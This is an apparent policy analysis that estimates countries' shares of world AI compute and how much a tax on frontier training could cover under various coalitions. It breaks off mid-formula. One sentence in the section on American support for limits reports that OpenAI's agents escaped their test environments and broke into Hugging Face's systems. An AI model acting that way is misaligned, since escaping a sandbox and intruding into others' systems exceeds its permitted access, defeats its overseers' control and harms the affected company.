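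The newest estimate of smuggling is larger in absolute terms. In December 2026, Nanos and colleagues wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. If that figure is the power of the servers and networking, it equals between 1 million H100e (if all the chips are H100s) and 1.8 million (if all are GB200s). They also found at least about $11 billion of suspect trade in the public statistics for 2026, which would buy roughly 600,000 H100e at the price used above. Adding the 660,000 through 2025 gives about 1.3 million, which is within that range. However, the trade codes include some ordinary servers, so the $11 billion may overstate the value of the AI chips.

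The world's stock has also grown since 2025. If it kept growing at its recent rate and reached about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, 1 to 1.8 million would be 2 to 4 percent of it. Smuggling would then have roughly doubled China's stock of such chips in a year, but their share of the world total would have stayed near 3 percent.

### Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

The totals so far exclude the chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that they had access to about 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. This is the largest source in its count and brings the total to 2.8 million, or 14 percent of the world's compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) gives a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million. The upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies could rent out after serving the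 American frontier developers, so it is a ceiling rather than an estimate of what Chinese firms rent. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower one, which is based on reported deals.

Some of those deals are large. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a Japanese cloud provider, and that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. The Decoder reported that ByteDance also planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, Tencent's deal covers about 38,000 H100e and ByteDance's plan about 90,000. American law allowed such rentals at the time.

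A second article in ChinaTalk also reached 2.8 million, by estimating how much compute China's AI services and training need, but it appears to count idle time twice. It starts with inference work that would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock, divides by 55 percent because installed chips are not always busy, and adds 128,000 for training. It then divides the resulting 558,000 by 20 percent, the share of all chips ever bought that are in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips. The number of chips actually at work averages about 270,000 over the year, and dividing that by 20 percent gives 1.4 million. The 20 percent is itself a guess from a range of 10 to 30 percent, so the calculation is weak evidence for or against 2.8 million.

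Chinese firms seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs, as the runs by Alibaba and ByteDance show. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but during training the chips exchange data mostly with one another, inside one data centre, so the developer's distance from them matters little.

A rented chip can be connected to three countries. For example, Oracle's cluster for ByteDance in Johor is in Malaysia, has an American provider and serves a Chinese developer. For a tax on data centres, the cluster should count for Malaysia, because the Malaysian government can inspect the building and collect the tax, and the Chinese government cannot. Counting it for China as well would make the world's shares add up to more than 100 percent. For a tax on chip owners, the cluster counts for the owner's country. For a tax on developers that applies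 wherever they rent chips, it counts for China. Estimators should therefore list rented compute separately and reassign it to another country only when the tax rule requires it.

ByteDance is a hard case even for a tax on developers. It earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle, and planned to use the Malaysian chips partly for customers elsewhere. A rule based on headquarters would assign all of its compute to China, while a rule based on where its researchers work would split the compute among countries.

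Rented compute is also easier to take away than chips inside China. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS (2026), announced a rule meant to stop Chinese firms from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The rental estimates from spring 2026 may therefore overstate how much compute Chinese firms can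 rent in 2027.

### Shares by the developer's country

Another way to compare countries is to add up the compute used to train their published AI models. Poleg does this in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, using Epoch AI's database of notable models and dividing any model that came from several countries equally among them. The United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in the database. This method suits a tax on developers because it assigns each model to its developer, wherever the chips were. But the database omits models whose training compute nobody has estimated, and training-compute figures exclude the experiments behind the finished models. A few very large training runs can also change a country's share from one year to the next.

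Figures for the end of 2025 allow a rough estimate of frontier training capacity by developer. The five large American developers used about 3.4 million H100e for research and training. ChinaTalk's demand calculation implies only about 128,000 for training in all of China, which would give the Americans 96 percent of the two countries' total. That calculation relies partly on disclosures by the Chinese developer DeepSeek about a single model, so the true Chinese number could be several times larger. If Chinese developers instead used 17 percent of their 2.8 million H100e for frontier research and training, the same fraction as worldwide, they would have about 480,000 and the American share would be 88 percent.

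The shares thus depend heavily on what the tax follows:

| What the tax follows | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | 72% (67–77%) | 10% (8–14%) |
| Owner of the chips | at least 79% | 10% (8–14%) |
| Developer, frontier training only | 88–96% | 4–12% |

The range for the American share by location is a judgment. It extends five points either way, enough to include both the 75 percent from the old cluster list and the 69 percent implied for the end of 2025. The last row leaves out developers in all other countries, so both of its shares are slightly too high. This row is also the least certain, because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how they divide their chips between training and serving users.

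## Estimating the shares of allied states and Gulf hubs

If the United States has 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 10 percent, all other countries together have about 18 percent. In mid-2026, when the industry had sold roughly 31 million H100e, that was about 5.6 million H100e. Their share had fallen from about 21 percent at the end of 2025. If the United States received 78 percent of the compute added over those six months, as 何 reported, and China received 10 percent, all other countries received about 12 percent.

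The March 2025 list of known clusters left just 10 percent for these countries. The customs figure is probably more accurate, because the list probably missed many smaller installations.

### Europe

The European Union had less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future in AI, gives about 5 percent for Europe as a whole, including Britain and Norway, down from 6 or 7 percent in early 2025.

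Europe's share may be nearer 3 percent. Europe 2031 also lists AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts and projects that they will total about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. It estimates the world's capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of that year, growing about 2.2-fold annually. That would make 66 gigawatts by the end of the year, of which 2 gigawatts is 3 percent. The European figure could be too low, because the list misses unannounced sites and ordinary data centres that hold some AI chips, or too high, because some of the planned sites will open late. A low share fits another comparison from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, in which all the major AI data centres known in Europe together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

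The evidence for the United Kingdom alone is poor. *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the data-centre company TRG Datacenters, puts the country's compute at 120,000 H100e, or 0.6 percent of what the industry had sold by the end of that year. The ranking is badly wrong about several other countries, as shown below, so its figure supports little more than a guess that the British share is under 1 percent.

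### Other allies, India and Southeast Asia

South Korea and Australia had no major AI chip sites publicly known to be operating in June 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Both surely have smaller ones. Tencent's deal with a Japanese cloud provider covers about 38,000 H100e. If those chips are all in Japan, the country has at least 0.1 percent of the world total. Canada and India have announced several projects of a gigawatt or more, but these are not evidence of what is running there now.

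Trade records give an upper limit on Malaysia's share. The country imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, 32 percent more than in all of 2024, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. Imports from February to April equalled about 12 percent of Nvidia's sales in those months.

The 2024 imports total $4.9 billion, which would buy about 195,000 H100s at $25,000 each. The $6.45 billion would buy another 260,000 H100s, or about 460,000 H100e of newer Blackwell chips, which deliver 1.8 times as much compute per dollar. Malaysia would then have imported between 450,000 and 660,000 H100e by April 2025, or 4.5 to 6.6 percent of the roughly 10 million sold worldwide by then.

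Not all of this compute stayed in Malaysia. Juniewicz found a gap in the records of trade with China equal to about 180,000 H100e, and subtracting all of it lowers Malaysia's share to between 3 and 5 percent. The share has probably fallen since, because the United States has received most of the new chips.

Singapore is harder still. Nvidia reports its revenue by where customers are billed, so its accounts don't show how many chips the country has. The remaining countries can only be estimated together, by subtraction:

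| Place | Share of world AI compute, mid-2026 | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Europe as a whole | 3–5% | Fair |
| of which the United Kingdom | probably under 1% | Poor |
| Malaysia | 1–5% | Poor; the upper end comes from 2025 imports |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | under 2%, probably under 1% | Poor |
| Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, Singapore, India and all others | 6–14% together | Remainder only |

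The last row is surprisingly large for countries with so few known big sites. It may include chips that customs records assign to a country that only assembles servers and ships them on, so crediting the whole row to American allies could overstate their share.

Foreign companies also own or use much of the compute in these countries. American firms own compute outside the United States equal to at least 7 percent of the world total, or about two-fifths of the 18 percent. Chinese firms rent perhaps another 1 million H100e abroad, some of it in these countries. Local developers do little frontier training, judging by Poleg's figures on notable models. An ally's participation would therefore add far more to a tax on data centres than to a tax on developers.

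### Four numbers for the Emirates

Reports on Gulf projects often confuse announced capacity, chips the US government has licensed for export, chips delivered, and capacity in operation. These quantities differ greatly for the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi.

The UAE campus has an announced capacity of 5 gigawatts. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). If the whole campus used Nvidia's GB300 chips, it would hold over 6 million H100e, more than every country outside the United States and China has today. But Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE* reported that part of the campus had no confirmed completion date.

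Licences came later than the announcement. In June 2025 American officials had not yet settled the security conditions for exporting the chips, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. In November the Commerce Department authorised G42, the Emirati company leading the project, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, and it gave the Saudi company Humain the same limit.

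The 35,000 chips are far fewer than the first phase could hold. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) quotes the analyst firm TrendForce, which estimates that a server with 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts. The first 200 megawatts could therefore power about 1,400 servers, or 100,000 chips, while the 35,000 chips would use only about 68 megawatts. Filling the two buildings requires more licences, or chips that another company brings in under its own licences.

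Nobody seems to have published a count of chips delivered. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that chips typically arrive at the end of construction, so most of the campus's chips would have arrived late in 2026 or are still to come. The campus has between zero and about 100,000 chips.

No capacity was running at the campus in early December 2026. G42's data-centre company, Khazna, had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, and the facility was entering commissioning, the testing before normal operation, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. A year earlier, the head of Mubadala, an Emirati state investment company, had said this phase would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). When full, the phase will have about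 250,000 H100e, or 0.5 percent of a world stock of 50 million. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, already had about that much running in December 2025.

The Emirates have other data centres, so the campus is a poor measure of the whole country, although it dominates the announced total. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that Khazna was about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman designed for AI.

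### Four numbers for Humain

Saudi Arabia's announcements are harder to add up because they may overlap. Humain, the state-backed AI company, has an infrastructure contractor for a 6-gigawatt campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). It is also building at Oxagon on the Red Sea, where work has begun on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 gigawatts (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)). Its joint venture with the American companies AMD and Cisco aims for up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. Some of the joint venture's chips could go into the same campuses, so adding the three figures could count that capacity twice.

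Much less is under way. In October Humain was still inviting bids to build a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) reports that Humain signed two loans in November, one for grid connections that could serve up to 1 gigawatt of computing equipment and the other for GPUs that would use about 25 megawatts, or one-fortieth as much.

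Unlike Stargate UAE, Humain has frontier-class chips running. AMD's MI355X chips are serving customers in Saudi Arabia, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The joint venture plans to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027. Separately, Humain plans to install about 27,000 Nvidia GPUs using 84 megawatts, from the last quarter of 2026 into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, these would provide about 68,000 H100e. The true figure would be higher because the 2027 deliveries are a newer, faster generation.

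| | UAE–US AI Campus | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | Campuses of 6 GW and 1.5 GW; up to 1 GW with AMD and Cisco, perhaps overlapping |
| Licensed in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent (about 68 MW) | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent (about 68 MW) |
| Delivered by late 2026 | No public count; at most about 100,000 chips for the first phase | No public count; includes the AMD chips now running |
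| Running in late 2026 | None; 200 MW in commissioning | AMD chips, probably tens of megawatts at most |

For coverage on the day a tax begins, only the last row counts.

### What the war in Iran changed

The war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, which retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

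Emirati officials are rethinking the 5-gigawatt campus, according to Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Reuters' sources expect a network of data centres across the country, some underground and with air defences, instead of one site. The first phase would continue at the current site, with added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

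The campus had no running capacity for the war to damage, so the war has so far mainly affected its plans. The first phase is a few months late, though the war is only one possible reason. The later phases could slip further. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank ten countries by the value of a typical AI data centre built there. In their ranking, an 18-month delay would move the Emirates from the top group to fourth. Epoch AI judged in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the worldwide build-out but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Such a disruption would affect American capacity too, because the Emirates have agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

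Estimators should therefore discount announced Gulf capacity more heavily than before the war. They should also check whether capacity that once ran is still running, since war damage won't appear in sales or import records.

### Who owns and uses the Gulf's capacity

Both national champions have close ties to their governments. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and brother of the president, controls G42. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain with the oil company Aramco, which has a 49 percent stake.

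American companies will be important users. OpenAI and Oracle are partners in Stargate UAE, along with Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the completed cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, which suggests that much of it will serve users rather than train models. In Saudi Arabia, 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's new Nvidia plan are for an American customer that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

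Chips like these would count towards the Gulf's share under a tax on data centres and the United States' share under a tax on developers. Under a tax on owners, whose share they count towards would depend on the contracts between the partners. Chinese developers are less likely to use the Emirati campus, because the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American chips.

### A ranking with more chips than the world had sold

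The TRG Datacenters ranking has very different figures for the Gulf. It lists 39.7 million H100e for the United States in 2025, 23.1 million for the United Arab Emirates and 7.2 million for Saudi Arabia. Its top ten countries total about 79 million.

The whole industry had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the Emirates alone could not have had 23.1 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported an earlier estimate of a little over 15 million for the industry.

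The ranking almost certainly counted planned clusters. TRG Datacenters took 746 clusters from Epoch AI's list and doesn't mention removing any that were unbuilt. The list does include unbuilt clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026) used it to chart planned expansion through 2030.

The ranking also gives the Emirates 6.4 gigawatts of power capacity, although the 5-gigawatt campus had nothing running in 2025. It may even have counted the 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster twice, because Stargate is inside the campus and counting the two separately would account for 6 of the 6.4 gigawatts.

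The number of chips is also far too small for the compute. The ranking lists about 188,000 chips and 23.1 million H100e for the Emirates, so each chip would have to be as fast as 123 H100s. A GB200 is as fast as about 2.5. Most of the compute must therefore come from entries with no chip count, as one would expect of projects that haven't ordered their chips. Even if all 188,000 chips were running and as fast as a GB200, they would provide only about 470,000 H100e, and the ranking would still be too high by a factor of about 50.

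Counting plans as if they were built explains only part of the ranking's figure. A megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e, so 6.4 gigawatts would provide 7.7 million. The ranking lists three times that, or about 3,600 H100e per megawatt. Perhaps some entries are based on future chips that do far more work per watt.

An error this large would make an estimate of coverage badly wrong. The better estimate is that a tax that left out the Emirates and Saudi Arabia would miss under 2 percent of the world's capacity. By the ranking's figures, the two countries have 38 percent of the top ten's compute, so the same tax would seem to miss more than a third of the world's capacity.

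One way to catch such errors is to check that the national figures for any date add up to no more than all the chips sold worldwide by then. The limit for running chips is lower, about 12 to 16 million H100e at the end of 2025. This check requires a sales estimate but no knowledge of any individual country, and the ranking's first row alone would have been enough to reject it.

The test can't detect a country whose share is too low, so a set of figures can pass it and still be wrong. For example, the ranking's figure for China would pass, though at 400,000 H100e it is only about a fifth of the best estimate for the end of 2025. An estimator should also compare each country's total with its known sites, and divide its compute by its chip count and, separately, by its power to check whether any real chip is that fast or that efficient.

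## Adding up plausible coalitions

If each member taxes the data centres on its own territory, a coalition covers the sum of its members' shares. The customs-based estimates put 72 percent of the world's AI compute in the United States and 10 percent in China. A tax in both countries would cover 82 percent, and a tax everywhere but China would cover 90 percent. Coverage is harder to estimate for coalitions that include only some of the other countries, because there is little evidence on how the remaining 18 percent is split among them.

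In the table, "allies" means Europe, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines, and "Gulf" means the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Counting all of Europe slightly overstates the allies' share, since Ireland, Switzerland and Austria have no defence treaty with the United States. The central estimate is 4 percent of the world's compute for Europe and 5 percent for the other allies. The 5 percent is half of what remains after subtracting Europe, Malaysia and the Gulf. Using half is a guess, so the third column gives bounds. At the low end the allies have only Europe's minimum of 3 percent, and at the high end they have everything except Malaysia's minimum of 1 percent. In the last column, the American share also varies from 67 to 77 percent and the Chinese share from 8 to 14 percent.

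| Coalition | Coverage | Bounds from the uncertain 18% | Bounds with American and Chinese errors too |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72% | none | 67–77% |
| United States and China | 82% | none | 75–91% |
| United States and allies | about 81% | 75–89% | 70–91% |
| United States, allies and Gulf | about 82% | 75–89% | 70–91% |
| Every country but China | 90% | none | 86–92% |
| Allies without the United States | about 9% | 3–17% | 3–24% |
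| Every country but the United States | 28% | none | 23–33% |

The allies add about 9 points, roughly as much as China would, although their economies together are at least as large as the American one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use 2025 figures of about 75 percent for the United States and 14 percent for China, which leave only 11 points for all other countries combined. The Gulf adds less than 2 points, and probably less than 1. Including the Gulf doesn't change the bounds, because its chips are counted in the same 18 percent as the allies' chips.

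Allies still matter for reasons that a count of installed chips leaves out. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, so the Netherlands can affect how much compute other countries get, even if it has little itself. A country with few data centres today could also attract many later if its neighbours tax them and it does not.

### Whether a coalition without the United States could reach a third

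All countries other than the United States together have 28 percent of the world's compute, so no coalition without the United States reaches a third. At the low end of the range for the American share, the others have 33 percent, which is still just under a third. That range is partly a judgment, and an American share slightly below it would overturn the result.

The American share would have to fall below 66.7 percent. For that to happen, the customs estimate would have to have wrongly placed about 1.7 million of the roughly 31 million H100e sold by mid-2026 in the United States, or left out about 2.5 million H100e in other countries. The second figure is four-fifths of the total the estimate implies for China.

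Smuggling is the largest known gap in the records, but much of it cannot change this result. Juniewicz found signs that servers recorded in Malaysia had gone on to China. Counting those servers in China instead of Malaysia changes both countries' shares but not the total outside the United States. Only chips that smugglers took out of the United States after import would raise that total.

The others would pass a third if the 2025 list of known clusters had undercounted Chinese sites by half relative to the rest. That would require China to have 26 percent of the world's compute, and no recent estimate is close to that. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026) puts US compute capacity at roughly seven times China's, which matches the customs shares almost exactly. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) uses a ratio of nine to one, which gives China 8 percent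 if the American share is 72 percent.

A coalition with neither the United States nor China is much further from a third. It would cover at most 18 percent on the central figures, and at most 25 percent if both countries' shares are at the bottom of their ranges.

### Coverage of new chips and of frontier training

The United States has a larger share of the most recent additions than of the stock. 何 reported an American share of 78 percent for the first half of 2026. The table below assumes that China received 10 percent and that the allies received half of the remaining 12 percent, just as they hold half of the remainder in the stock.

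Frontier training is harder to assign to countries because nobody has published where it takes place. 何 also wrote that the United States had about 75 percent of frontier capacity at the end of 2025, but this looks like the old share from the cluster list, which covered AI clusters of all kinds. The developers' shares give a rough figure. American developers do an estimated 88 to 96 percent of frontier research and training, counting only the United States and China. American companies keep at least 9 percent of their own compute abroad (7 of 79 points). If American developers do 9 percent of their training abroad, 80 to 87 percent of frontier training takes place in the United States. Chinese firms rent a little over a third of their compute abroad, so if they do the same share of their training there, 3 to 8 percent takes place in China.

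| Coalition | All compute, mid-2026 | Added in first half of 2026 | Frontier training, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72% | 78% | 80–87% |
| United States and China | 82% | 88% | 88–90% |
| United States and allies | about 81% | about 84% | 86–92% |
| Every country but China | 90% | 90% | 92–97% |
| Every country but the United States | 28% | 22% | 13–20% |

The Chinese share of new compute may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so most of a 10 percent share would have to come from smaller Chinese chipmakers, legal imports or smuggling. If China received only 5 percent, all other countries together would have received 95 percent. The American figure and the 22 percent for everyone else would not change.

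The frontier column depends on more assumptions, and the American figure would be lower if developers keep more than 9 percent of their training abroad. The largest sites suggest that little frontier compute is in China. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had only three of the 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July. It also puts the large sites' combined capacity at 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of deployed compute. That implies a world total of 44 million, far more than the industry had sold by then, so the 27 percent figure is unreliable.

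The United States alone may therefore cover as large a share of frontier training compute as the whole allied coalition covers of AI compute in general. Adding partners to a tax on frontier training would increase coverage even less than it does in the first table.

### American support for limits, and for taxes

One American law could cover 72 percent of the world's compute, so the American government's willingness to tax matters more than any other government's. Support for restraining frontier AI grew in the United States in 2026, but very little of it was for a tax on risk.

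Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk then called for the industry to pace frontier development. Parrack defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research and development below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that labs use for it.

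Such a cap would apply to almost the same quantity as a tax on frontier training capacity, and officials would need the same reports from companies to enforce either. Both policies would lead a developer to give up some research, but a tax would also make it pay for the research it kept doing. The executives' support for pacing is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a tax. Amodei's suggested 3 percent tax would fall on revenue from model usage, not on training.

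Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage over China is its compute, not its lead of a few months in research. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The same argument suggests that the United States could impose the tax alone. If a tax halved American research compute and China's stayed the same, a ratio of nine to one would become 4.5 to one.

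Many supporters of pacing argue that if advanced AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down in parallel, a position described in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December. They therefore want stricter controls on chips and on remote access to them. An American tax passed on these terms would probably come with tighter export controls, which would make a joint tax with China harder to negotiate.

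Bills in Congress show the same preference for rules. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill on catastrophic risk that would require developers to submit advanced models for federal evaluation and fine those that refuse. A risk tax, by contrast, would charge even developers that followed every rule.

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats won control of Congress in November amid a growing backlash against data centres, according to Rhodium Group. That improves the chances of some kind of AI tax, but voters who object to data centres are more likely to want a tax on electricity than one on training runs. President Trump could veto either tax.

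### Allies that regulate and compete for data centres

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating frontier models. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

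These rules apply to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever it trained the model. The EU can therefore regulate American developers even though it has less than 5 percent of the world's compute. A tax on training in European data centres would not cover models trained elsewhere. The EU could tax access to its customers instead, but its influence would then depend on its share of AI sales, which has little to do with its share of chips.

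The Commission's power to regulate also does not include a power to tax. EU tax laws normally need the consent of all 27 governments. A 2018 proposal for a common tax on digital services failed because a few governments, including Ireland and Sweden, objected. Countries could act alone, but each has only a fraction of Europe's 3 to 5 percent.

American resistance is another obstacle. In June 2025, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That same month, the G7 agreed to exempt American-owned companies from central parts of the 15 percent global minimum tax, after members of Congress proposed retaliatory taxes. More than 130 countries, including the United States, had backed the minimum tax in 2021, but Congress never enacted it.

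These disputes are strong evidence against a coalition of allies that leaves out the United States, since the largest frontier developers are American and would be its main taxpayers. They are weaker evidence against a coalition that includes the United States, because the American objection has been to other governments taxing American companies. That objection would be much weaker if the United States levied the same tax and kept the revenue from its own territory. But given what happened to the minimum tax, the American 72 percent probably shouldn't be counted until Congress passes the law.

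Governments already cooperate on AI hardware. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on secure supply chains for chips and AI, with Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and others. The United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. Members could use this forum to discuss a tax, but they formed it to secure their supply of chips, and the declaration doesn't commit any of them to taxing chips.

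Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a coalition of democracies that would also focus mainly on building. Its members would speed up approvals for one another's data-centre investments, secure critical minerals and do joint research on AI safety. They would also adopt common standards for transparency and incident reporting, which a risk tax would need too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count tax revenue among the benefits of hosting data centres and advise governments against tax cuts for an already lucrative industry. But a country that wants this revenue has a reason to attract more data centres, while a risk tax is meant to reduce the activity it taxes.

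Some allies may also feel they are already at too much of a disadvantage to add a tax. In the same researchers' financial model, a typical AI data centre takes 24 months from project approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $540 million of a lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, while losing the usual state tax breaks costs about $340 million. A German government trying to attract data centres despite the long wait would be reluctant to add a tax of that size, though less so if the United States charged the same tax.

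### The Gulf and Southeast Asia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have even less reason to join. Both governments are investing heavily to become exporters of AI services, and a tax on data centres would fall partly on companies they control. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also warn against relying on the Gulf states because of their close ties to the Chinese government and the danger of war.

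The United States has leverage over the Gulf states because they need American licences to buy advanced chips. It could make a matching tax a condition of future licences. This would matter mainly in later years, since the Gulf has little compute today.

Malaysia, with 1 to 5 percent of the world's compute, could be a larger gap, and it is not a treaty ally. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the region's data-centre industry as booming. The new American licence requirements could slow that boom, and so the growth of untaxed compute, even if no government there joins a coalition. But the requirements would not make chips already installed subject to a tax, and governments that resent the requirements may be less willing to cooperate on a tax.

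### China

If China joined the United States, coverage would rise to 82 percent. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and released an action plan. The plan called for international work on AI safety and for more computing infrastructure, but did not propose a tax on training.

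China's spending suggests it is unlikely to join a taxing coalition. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it has put more than $150 billion into its AI supply chain since 2014, and it added a support package of up to $47.5 billion in 2024. A Chinese risk tax would take back part of what the government pays to expand compute. China could do both, as countries that subsidise car factories also tax petrol, but it has shown no sign of planning to.

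China's relations with the United States make an early agreement unlikely. Days before Trump left to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, the Commerce Department announced its rule against Chinese use of overseas data centres. Rhodium Group expects China to keep pursuing self-reliance in chips. It also thinks fear of Chinese retaliation may stop the United States from committing fully to controls.

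A more limited arrangement might tax some Chinese training without China's agreement. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent compute from American hyperscalers. If the United States taxed hyperscalers on the training capacity they rent out, their Chinese customers would pay part of the tax through higher prices. The tax would not cover chips inside China.

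The least likely coalition is every country but the United States. China and America's allies would have to agree on a tax that the United States would see as aimed at its companies. They would then tax only the compute those companies keep abroad. By the rough estimate above, at least four-fifths of frontier training would remain untaxed in the United States.

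## How much coverage keeps leakage small

An American tax would cover 72 percent of the world's frontier AI compute, and a joint tax with China would cover 82 percent. Whether either is enough to keep leakage small depends on how much untaxed data centres expand when the tax makes training more expensive. A small model of a single market shows how coverage and this expansion together determine leakage. The best real-world comparison is carbon pricing, whose leakage economists have studied since the early 1990s.

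### A model with one world market

The model is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose developers everywhere buy training compute in one world market at one price. The tax's coverage is the share *s* of this compute that data centres in the coalition supply. Untaxed data centres supply the rest, 1 − *s*. The tax leads the coalition's data centres to supply less, so the world price rises. Developers then buy less, and untaxed data centres supply more.

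The demand elasticity *e* is the percentage by which the world's purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The supply elasticity *h* is the percentage by which untaxed data centres increase their supply. If the price rises by a small amount, *x* percent, purchases fall by *ex* percent and untaxed supply grows by *hx* percent. That growth equals *h*(1 − *s*)*x* percent of the world total. Because supply must still equal purchases, the coalition's cut has to match the fall in purchases plus the growth in untaxed supply. Leakage is the growth outside divided by the cut inside, and *x* drops out:

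*L* = *h*(1 − *s*) ÷ (*e* + *h*(1 − *s*))

For example, suppose the world uses 1,000 units of training compute, the coalition supplies 720 of them, and the elasticities of demand and untaxed supply are both 1. The tax makes the coalition supply 100 fewer units. Each 1 percent rise in the price reduces purchases by 10 units and adds 2.8 units of untaxed supply, so the price has to rise by about 7.8 percent to offset the 100-unit cut. Untaxed data centres then add 22 units, so the world total falls by 78 and leakage is 22 percent.

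Only the ratio of the two elasticities matters, so a table can show the results for three values of *h*/*e*:

| *h*/*e* | Leakage at 72% coverage (United States) | At 82% (United States and China) | At 90% (every country but China) | Coverage needed to keep leakage to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5% | 3% | 2% | 44% |
| 1 | 22% | 15% | 9% | 89% |
| 3 | 46% | 35% | 23% | 96% |

The last column comes from turning the formula round. To keep leakage at or below a limit *L*\*, coverage must be at least

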